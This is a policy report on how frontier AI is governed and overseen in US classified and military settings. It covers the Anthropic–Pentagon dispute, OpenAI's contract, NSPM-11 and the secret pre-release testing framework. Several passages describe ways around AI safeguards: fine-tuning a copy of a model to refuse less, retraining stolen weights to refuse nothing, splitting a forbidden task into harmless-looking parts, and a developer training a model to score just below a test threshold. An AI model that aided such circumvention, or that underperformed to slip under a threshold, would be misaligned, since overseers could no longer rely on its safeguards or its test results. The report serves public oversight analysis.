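A rule of thumb puts the computation for training at 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Suppose an agency wants to train a model with 200 billion weights on 1.5 million reports of 500 words each, or about a billion tokens. That takes

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 1.2 × 10^21 operations.

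Sixty-four chips like those in Lux, running at a third of their peak speed, would finish in about three hours. With a hundred times as much text, they would take 13 days. The equipment would fit in a small server room.

Reinforcement learning can need a lot of computing power, because the model has to generate many attempts at each problem before training can reward the good ones. Changing which requests a model refuses can need much less, and sometimes takes only a few thousand training examples. An agency with a copy of a finished model could therefore make it refuse less often without a supercomputer, though it would need engineers who knew how.

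This work makes almost no difference under laws that count computation, because training on the 1.5 million reports would add about a thousandth of one per cent to a total of 10^26 operations.

### Proposals to move development deliberately

Some people want governments to take over frontier training or share control of it. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). The Genesis order also describes its effort as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but it leaves companies in charge of training their own models.

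In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares three ways to develop advanced AI: private companies, a national project, and a partnership of companies and allied governments led by the United States. He ranks the national project first for security, because a state can impose strict vetting and guard its sites. When he wrote, none of the companies could reliably keep out organised criminals, let alone a hostile state. He also thinks a national project would be safer than a private one, because investors and competitors put pressure on companies to release products quickly.

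But he ranks the national project last on resistance to misuse, because it would concentrate power in one government, which could use AI to undermine democracy. To show how closed such a project can become, he cites the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid its funding from the cabinet, the vice president and Congress. A national AI project could also hide the start of a training run more easily than a joint one.

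Belfield prefers the allied partnership. The partners would have to tell each other when a training run would take place, how long it would last, and what computing power and data it would use. They could share redacted test results with rival states to reassure them. An ally that disliked a decision could object publicly or withdraw its money, and public debate in several countries would make the project harder to conceal.

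This check may be weaker than his ranking suggests. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions, with allies informed or consulted, and he would put the computers in the United States under American security. An ally's threat to leave would matter a lot before the partners built the data centres, but much less once one of them held a trained model. Bringing all frontier training to one site would mean inspectors had only one place to watch, but researchers who objected to its safety practices could not take their skills to a rival developer.

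His financial argument has weakened since 2024. He assumed that frontier runs might reach 10^29 operations by 2030 and need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars, which few companies could afford. He acknowledged that better algorithms would make his proposals less compelling. Companies have since built gigawatt sites themselves, and Anthropic has advanced the frontier with runs below 10^26 operations. The security argument does not depend on the size of the run, and weak security at companies matters more if small runs can produce dangerous models.

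A government that set up a state-led project would be moving frontier training by its own decision, whether or not civilian law contained an exemption. Exemptions would still affect which rules applied afterwards. California could not regulate a federal agency's training without permission from Congress, so the law creating a national project would have to supply most of the oversight.

### What outsiders could not detect

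Outsiders would probably notice a new government site on the scale of New Carlisle, because a gigawatt site would need a power supply and cooling equipment that are hard to conceal. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find data centres through news, company announcements and satellite images, then estimate their power and computing capacity, partly from building permits. A cluster the size of Lux would be much easier to miss. At launch, Epoch AI's public database covered 13 large American sites, which held only about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide.

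Satellite images also cannot show what the chips are computing. A developer could pretrain a model for an intelligence agency in its ordinary data centre, and from outside this would look the same as training its next public product. By the estimates above, a run at California's threshold would occupy the largest commercial site for less than two days. The government is unlikely to be training frontier models on its own computers because they are small, but this does not rule out secret training on a company's computers.

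Belfield suggests ways to close part of this gap. Auditors could receive usage reports from large data centres and send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be running an undeclared training job. The test would show that the chip was in use without revealing what it was computing. His proposals built on federal reporting rules from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A government could also exempt its own projects from any replacement rules.

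Outsiders could not tell whether anyone had further trained a classified copy of a model, which documents it had learned from, whether it now refused fewer requests, or whether anyone had tested it afterwards. They would have to rely on a disclosure by the developer or the government, or on a leak.

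## Can a developer keep its own safety limits in classified work?

Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act restricts what the Pentagon may lawfully do with a frontier model. Any restriction has to come from older laws, the Pentagon's own policies or the developer. Anthropic tried to keep two limits on military use, and the Pentagon barred the company from its supply chain. OpenAI accepted wording close to what Anthropic had refused, and says it can enforce similar limits through its own safety systems.

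### Anthropic's limits before the dispute

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, run separate software that detects and blocks them, or forbid some uses by contract. Commercial versions of Claude have all three protections, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Claude Gov, which the Pentagon had used since March 2025, had fewer. Its monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

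The usage policy for military customers was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would pick a target and launch the attack itself. Both limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

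The limits caused little trouble at first. While they were in place, the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a top secret facility clearance.

### From negotiation to blacklist

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage limits and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract to buy AI, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too.

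Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could eventually resolve the objection about weapons, but they would strengthen the legal objection about surveillance because they can learn more from the same data.

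Relying partly on private sources, the blogger Zvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the Pentagon and Anthropic agreed on most of the text. The Pentagon offered to keep human oversight and the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate", but Anthropic's lawyers feared that the phrase would let the Pentagon decide that no override was appropriate. The Pentagon later offered to remove most uses of the phrase but insisted on analysing large amounts of third-party data about Americans. If Zvi is right, the talks failed more over surveillance than over weapons.

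Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

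Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks the same day.

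Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract, saying he thought they were "very close". Two days earlier, he had written the four-page memo that justified the designation. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had demanded a role in approving operations and had become hostile in the press. Michael later explained the complaint about approval by saying that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit.

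### Two designations, two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

The California case concerned a 2010 law on the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier a saboteur. By then government lawyers had dropped the argument that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and instead argued that it might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon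 free to choose another supplier.

The other case concerned a 2018 law on the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use. The law does not mention an adversary. The D.C. Circuit decided the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. The majority rejected the free speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not on the company's opinions about AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

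The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement, but the judges also read the facts differently. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The D.C. Circuit's majority described a dispute that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin described one comment to a software vendor, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use. The majority also wrote that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. In the example in Lin's ruling, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

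The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more for other developers because the majority counted trained restrictions as part of the risk. A developer can delete a contract clause, but nearly every commercial model has been trained to refuse some requests. The company in that case had also rejected the Pentagon's terms, so the ruling may not apply to a developer that accepts them. Even so, developers negotiating over refusals now know that one appeals court has accepted refusals as grounds for exclusion.

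On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

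Meanwhile the exclusion stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin's ruling removes the wider ban on dealings with Anthropic and blocks agencies from carrying out Trump's order. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

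### What OpenAI accepted

An OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that the company's signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". As described, the first two resemble Anthropic's two limits. But the contract language that OpenAI published, which Zvi reproduces, allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", and its limits mostly follow existing rules. For instance, the restriction on weapons applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

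The difference would show if the Pentagon revised its policy to let a group of drones attack without a person approving each strike. Anthropic's clause would still have forbidden the use of Claude. OpenAI's would allow the use of its model unless the contract preserves the policy as it stood at signing. OpenAI said its wording does preserve it, but Zvi reports that almost all the lawyers whose opinions he had seen disagreed. He thinks OpenAI's claim is more plausible for weapons, because the clause cites a Pentagon directive by its date, but he considers that directive a weak barrier anyway.

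The original wording on surveillance barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Three days after signing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments. The new text forbids the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It also bars using personal data bought from companies to deliberately track or monitor Americans.

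Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, called this an improvement if both sides act in good faith, because current law lets intelligence agencies search purchased data about Americans. He also described how a determined Pentagon lawyer might get around it. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, "surveillance" is a technical term for intercepting communications, so the lawyer could say that searching purchased location records is only data analysis. A single search for people in Tulsa who went to a mosque and booked a trip to New York might not count as "tracking" or "monitoring" either, because nobody is named in advance and the search is not ongoing.

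OpenAI relies less on these words than on the safety systems it runs itself. According to Zvi, the company seems to believe that it can install whatever safeguards it chooses and that the Pentagon will respect the model's refusals.

A lawful-use clause may undermine that plan. Zvi writes that both sides in the Anthropic talks believed such a clause would make it illegal to design safeguards to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. On that view, OpenAI could block illegal requests but not lawful ones that are merely alarming. The contract's "System Oversight" section might settle who prevails when the model refuses, but the government redacted all of it. OpenAI's claim to control its own safeguards therefore rests on its word and on clauses outsiders cannot read.

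### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The Pentagon had also directly sought models that refuse fewer requests. A contract document released to The Intercept defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI says it never agreed to that language. Its spokesman said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI objected. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That denial is narrower, because it would also be true if OpenAI had signed a version containing the phrase and a later version had replaced it.

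The paperwork is not fully consistent with either denial. None of the released documents is marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded contract with the same version number as the disputed document. The Justice Department lawyer who had confirmed that the disputed document was the signed contract withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a firm date.

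OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because two versions of a contract can easily share a number while lawyers are still exchanging drafts. The missing final text would settle the matter. The most important point here is that the Pentagon asked for the language, and OpenAI concedes this.

The request may have had a legitimate purpose. A model that refuses to discuss explosives is little use to an analyst reading captured bomb-making manuals, and the Centers for Disease Control had a similar problem with Claude. Anthropic built Claude Gov to refuse less. But the document does not define "minimal" or list any requests that the model should still refuse. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the phrase probably means a model with few safeguards or none.

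### Should a supplier be able to limit lawful military use?

The government's main argument is that authority over military decisions belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can remove a president who misuses military power, but not a company's chief executive. Khlaaf, who criticises the military's use of AI, partly agrees, telling The Intercept that private companies should not make decisions about warfare that are the duty of states.

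The practical argument against letting a supplier keep its own limits is that they create uncertainty for the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticises Lin for giving too little weight to what happens when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses. An officer planning an operation needs to know beforehand whether a tool will work and whether the supplier will object to its use. If Michael's account of having to call Anthropic for an exception is accurate, that arrangement is a bad one for wartime.

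These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but much weaker reasons to punish a supplier that offers limited terms and lets the customer walk away. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. Zvi adds that restrictions on use are normal in defence contracts and that demanding a clause allowing all lawful use is unusual.

Critics of the lawful-use standard reply that it is too weak because the law has not caught up with AI. An agency that bought the location records of a million phones used to need many analysts to learn much from them, and that need protected people even where the law did not. A language model could summarize each owner's habits, and every step might be lawful. Autonomous weapons raise a different problem because some of the relevant rules are Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

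The standard also depends on who decides what is lawful. Zvi concludes from OpenAI's public statements that the company trusts the Pentagon to decide. But Altman said that OpenAI would refuse unconstitutional orders even if the Pentagon considered them lawful, and Zvi cannot reconcile the two positions. Such a dispute might never reach a judge if the programme is classified.

A vendor's limits are a poor substitute for legislation, in part because a company can drop them whenever it likes. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in 2024. But as long as Congress has not set a limit, removing the vendor's limits leaves the decision entirely to the customer.

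### What a developer can verify after delivery

A limit written only into a contract works if the developer can find out about a breach, and Anthropic mostly could not. The California court found that Anthropic's role ended with supplying the model. Afterwards, the company could not read the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. This contradicts some early accounts, including Zvi's, which said Anthropic could monitor queries on classified networks.

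During the war with Iran, Anthropic knew little about how the military was using Claude. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing campaign, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. Neither use would necessarily have broken Anthropic's limits, because a person may have approved each target, but Anthropic could not check whether that had happened.

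A developer in this position would have to learn of a breach from the customer, a journalist or someone with a security clearance who was willing to risk disclosing it. It could then sue or refuse to supply the next model, but it could not take back the one already installed. Trump also threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out.

OpenAI may be better placed to keep its limits because it operates its own safeguards and has engineers alongside military users. An engineer with a clearance might notice a forbidden use but could not simply describe it to colleagues without clearances. The clauses OpenAI has published also do not make clear whether the company can read prompts or must report a breach to anyone outside the Pentagon.

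OpenAI's arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the case against Anthropic. Michael's memo treated a supplier's ability to alter a system during operations as an unacceptable danger. Anthropic had no such ability, while OpenAI says it updates its safety systems itself. Unless the redacted terms restrict those updates, the Pentagon has accepted from OpenAI a form of control that it called a security threat in Anthropic's case. A developer needs this kind of access to verify its limits, so whether the Pentagon grants it may depend on how much it trusts the company.

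Trained refusals are part of the model, so they don't depend on the developer seeing how it is used. But the model usually has only the text it is given. If an analyst asks it to rank 5,000 phones by how often they visited an address, that text may not show whether the owners are foreign soldiers or American protesters. A user can also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. Refusals therefore work better against requests that are dangerous in themselves, such as a request for instructions for making a nerve agent, than against surveillance, where the harm depends on whose data the model is reading and why.

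### Pressure without an exemption

The Anthropic dispute does not fit the claim that security exemptions move work into less overseen settings. Neither of Anthropic's limits was required by an AI law, so no exemption could have removed them. The pressure to drop them came from the customer, which would have wanted them gone even if every AI law had applied fully to military work.

That pressure also put far more money at stake than an exemption would save. Anthropic told the California court that the government's actions, if they stood in full, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". This is the company's own estimate, made in a lawsuit, and it includes the effect of the contractor ban that Lin struck down. But even a $2 billion loss would be 40 times the $50 million a year in compliance costs assumed for the hypothetical developer. A company deciding whether to keep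 a safety limit would have much more reason to consider the customer's reaction than SB 53.

Exemptions can still weaken a developer's position when it negotiates safety limits with the Pentagon. If a statute required every version of a model to refuse certain tasks, a developer could tell the Pentagon that the law required those refusals. That argument might fail under SB 53's clause on federal contracts, because a contract term demanding fewer refusals could override the conflicting duty.

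The dispute moved work from one developer to others, as the Pentagon replaced Claude on its classified networks. OpenAI, which took on some of that work, had agreed to allow all lawful uses, and the Pentagon's May agreements with eight companies set a similar standard. A developer that insists on stricter limits is now less likely to do classified work, so its engineers are less likely to be there to notice if something goes wrong.

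## Who oversees AI in classified settings?

Many officials can examine AI on a classified network, but most work for the part of government that uses it. Since 2025, the Pentagon has halved the staff of its independent weapons-testing office. Over the same period, the White House has scrapped its public rules for national security AI and ordered new ones that are partly secret. The government now also tests commercial models in secret, so classified and public settings differ less than before.

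### The Pentagon's reviewers and testers

The Department of Defense's best-known AI rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Most of these weapons need senior approval before development and again before troops receive them. The second approval must come from the under secretaries for policy and acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A working group that includes the Pentagon's top lawyer, AI chief and director of operational testing advises them. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need".

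These officials have the clearances to inspect a weapon and the authority to stop it, but they answer to the defence secretary, who may want the weapon quickly. The directive also omits much of what a frontier model would do in a war. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. At present, a drone that picks its own target needs the review, but a language model that gives an officer a ranked list of targets probably does not, even if the officer approves each one within seconds.

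Outsiders learn little about how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it. In June 2026 the White House ordered an updated directive by 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so Congress should hear of a revision even if the public does not.

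Operational testing means trying a system under realistic conditions with the kind of troops who will use it. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), Congress created a separate office for this because it feared that the armed services were testing weapons inadequately and not keeping lawmakers informed. The testing office reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. It cannot cancel a weapon, but a major programme may not enter full production until the tests are complete and the office's director has reported on them.

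Hegseth ordered cuts to the office on 27 May 2025. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office would shrink from 94 staff to 46, 30 of them civilians. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites a report that the testing office's budget would fall by 80 per cent.

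*Weapon Systems Testing*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the effects of staff cuts at the Pentagon's testing office, including the effects on classified programmes. It found that the cuts reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its 2025 list. Remaining staff said they each had to cover more programmes, and the office now has almost six programmes for every civilian employee, up from about two. Former defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, that weapons might reach troops faster, but at the risk of losing independent oversight.

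The cuts' effect on frontier models is less clear. The rule about full production was written for tanks and aircraft, and an AI model has no production line. A prototype agreement with a $200 million ceiling is also too small to count as a major programme on cost alone. The office can oversee smaller and classified programmes, but with half its former staff it seems unlikely to take on many AI models.

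### Inspectors general and Congress

Inspectors general choose what to investigate and have staff with clearances. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand records about a classified AI system, but can only recommend that the military stop using it. The defence secretary can block an inquiry into intelligence or operational plans on national security grounds, but must then explain the decision to Congress. A president can also dismiss an inspector general, as Trump did with the Pentagon's in January 2025.

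Congress's armed services and intelligence committees are the main overseers outside the executive branch. They can hold closed hearings, attach conditions to the yearly defence bill and deny funding. Denying funding can stop a programme, but it can take most of a year, and a committee has to know about a problem first. When Warren asked about the May 2026 agreements for classified networks, the Pentagon had told Congress little more than that the uses would be lawful. A developer could update a model several times before a committee learned enough to object to the original version.

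### From the 2024 memorandum to NSPM-11

Under the White House budget office's 2025 rules, an agency that uses AI for decisions with serious effects on people must test it beforehand, assess its likely impact and monitor it, and must stop using it if it cannot meet these standards. The rules exclude national security systems, even when a mistake could do serious harm. They cover a model that helps a veterans' hospital choose treatments, for example, but not the same model when it helps a spy agency decide whom to watch.

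President Biden filled part of this gap in October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). An accompanying public framework banned some uses, such as removing human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments and testing for other high-impact uses. The memorandum also gave the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISI, a leading role in checking commercial models before release. It directed the NSA and the Energy Department to develop classified tests for cyber and nuclear dangers.

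On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", almost certainly including the public framework. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The White House ordered a replacement policy and a classified annex within 90 days, but the policy doesn't have to be published. The standard testing methods were due by 3 October, to be published only "where appropriate".

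Commentators disagree about whether this loosens oversight. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), thinks the new memorandum pays only "lip service" to civil liberties. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as part of a more cautious turn, partly because it requires testing.

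NSPM-11 requires testing and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping AI use lawful. But its requirements focus more on whether a system works and stays available than on whom it might harm. Courts are also unlikely to enforce it at an outsider's request because, like most presidential directives, it creates no legal rights against the government. When a public framework contains bans, journalists and members of Congress can at least compare an agency's conduct with them. A classified annex might contain equally strict bans, but outsiders could not make that comparison.

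The memorandum also weakens one possible overseer, the developer. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic, that a supplier might switch off a tool during an operation. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a commercial model can withdraw it the same day, but on a classified network it would have to persuade the government first. OpenAI says it updates its own safeguards on such networks, though it would presumably need approval for any major change.

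### How commercial testing became partly secret

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, applies to commercial models, including those with no military customers. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified hacking benchmark and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

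The same order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model under development is covered and then give the government up to 30 days' access. This access comes before the model goes to other "trusted partners", which the government helps select, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those partners might receive a model well before the public does, although news accounts usually describe the government's access as coming before public release. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence.

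The administration finished the framework around 1 August and kept it private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The sources gave no clear definition of "state-of-the-art", so a small developer that was not invited to the White House has little way of knowing whether its next model would be covered.

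The order did not require this much secrecy. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework.

CAISI had been the more open of the government's testers. In May it announced an interagency group to test models before release for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. Later that month the Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser about the reports.

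The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote in August that one head had lost the job after four days in April and that the next had resigned in July after three months. He also asked why the centre had removed documents about its agreements with companies. The ban on publishing was not complete, however. In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The public may therefore learn more from the US government about the dangers of Chinese models than of American ones.

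The NSA has become more important in the meantime. Its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Few organisations know more about hacking, but the agency has mixed interests because it also hacks foreign targets. A model that finds unknown software flaws is dangerous to release, and the NSA might value it for that same ability. The classified benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model could pass it and still give dangerous help with biology.

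### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Access returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, despite the order's statement about licences. According to a records request by Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit group, undisclosed trusted partners had access to Anthropic's models before the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

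The Commerce Department removed two leading products at once, whereas California's attorney general would have to sue for a fine. Supporters of strict oversight might welcome a power to stop a model this quickly, but the government also decided which customers could regain access first, without telling the public who they were. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor has a strong reason to join a framework described as voluntary.

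Export controls limit what companies may supply to foreigners, so they would do little to prevent the Pentagon from running a dangerous model on its own network in the United States. The decision to stop running it would belong mainly to the defence secretary.

### The 60 withheld pages

Protect Democracy requested the US AI evaluation framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. The government soon sent 132 pages, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

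In mid-September the two sides narrowed the request to four kinds of record. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them, even in part. Protect Democracy posted the accompanying index, which lists each record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what the index lists:

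| Records | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Presidential communications, internal deliberations, legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming approved trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

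The index is informative despite the refusal. The framework is only seven pages long, so it may leave officials a lot of discretion. The first message about trusted partners is dated 25 June, more than a month before the framework was finished, which fits Protect Democracy's account of the Anthropic episode. When asked for the legal authority behind the framework, the government pointed to the draft order. That suggests it has no separate legal opinion, although the agencies might have searched too narrowly.

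The reason for withholding the trusted partners' names is fairly persuasive, since they came from developers' confidential customer lists and might help hackers choose targets. The need to keep all seven pages of the framework secret is less clear. Disclosing how long a review lasts or how a company can contest a decision would presumably not help an enemy. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal when it reported on the index in November.

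More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. They include Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

### Why some testing has to be secret

Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires detailed questions and correct answers, and much of that knowledge is classified. A tester without clearance could not tell a workable design from a plausible mistake, and publishing the questions with their answers would reveal the information the test is meant to protect. Hacking tests have a similar problem, because the most realistic ones use software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Secret questions also stay out of training data, so a model cannot get a high score by memorising them.

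Secure facilities also protect a model's weights from theft. Anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's safeguards and retrain it to refuse nothing. NSPM-11 directs the security agencies to offer developers threat intelligence, help with vetting staff and better protection for data centres. If a model is dangerous enough, keeping its weights in a guarded building may protect the public better than letting many researchers examine them.

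These arguments justify hiding test questions, exploits and some results, but they are weaker reasons for hiding the rules. A developer that knew the threshold might train a model to score just below it, but the order already lets officials share assessments with developers. The assessment of Kimi K3 shows that a government can publish a useful finding about hacking without publishing the hacks. Officials could also disclose how many models they tested and how often a developer had to make changes.

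### Khlaaf's objections

Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, doubts that the Pentagon tests frontier models properly even in secret. She told DefenseScoop, in *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, that defence testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon took to award the 2025 agreements. She thought the four companies' models would probably fail the standards for systems that support critical military work, judging by public test results.

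A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department would assess risks and opportunities during prototyping. That is reasonable for an experiment on harmless data. Khlaaf replies that experiments carry risks too, since a model fine-tuned on military data can reveal that data in its answers. Small errors in routine paperwork can also end up in intelligence and planning. The objection has become stronger since 2025 because the military now uses these models on classified networks.

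She adds that the independent assessment she wants has long been normal for military equipment. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, takes a similar view without opposing the projects. He told DefenseScoop that confidence should come from both the companies' own tests and the government's ability to run its own. He thought the government could do much more with access to the models' weights than it could by just using the models. Anthropic said at the time that it did not share its weights.

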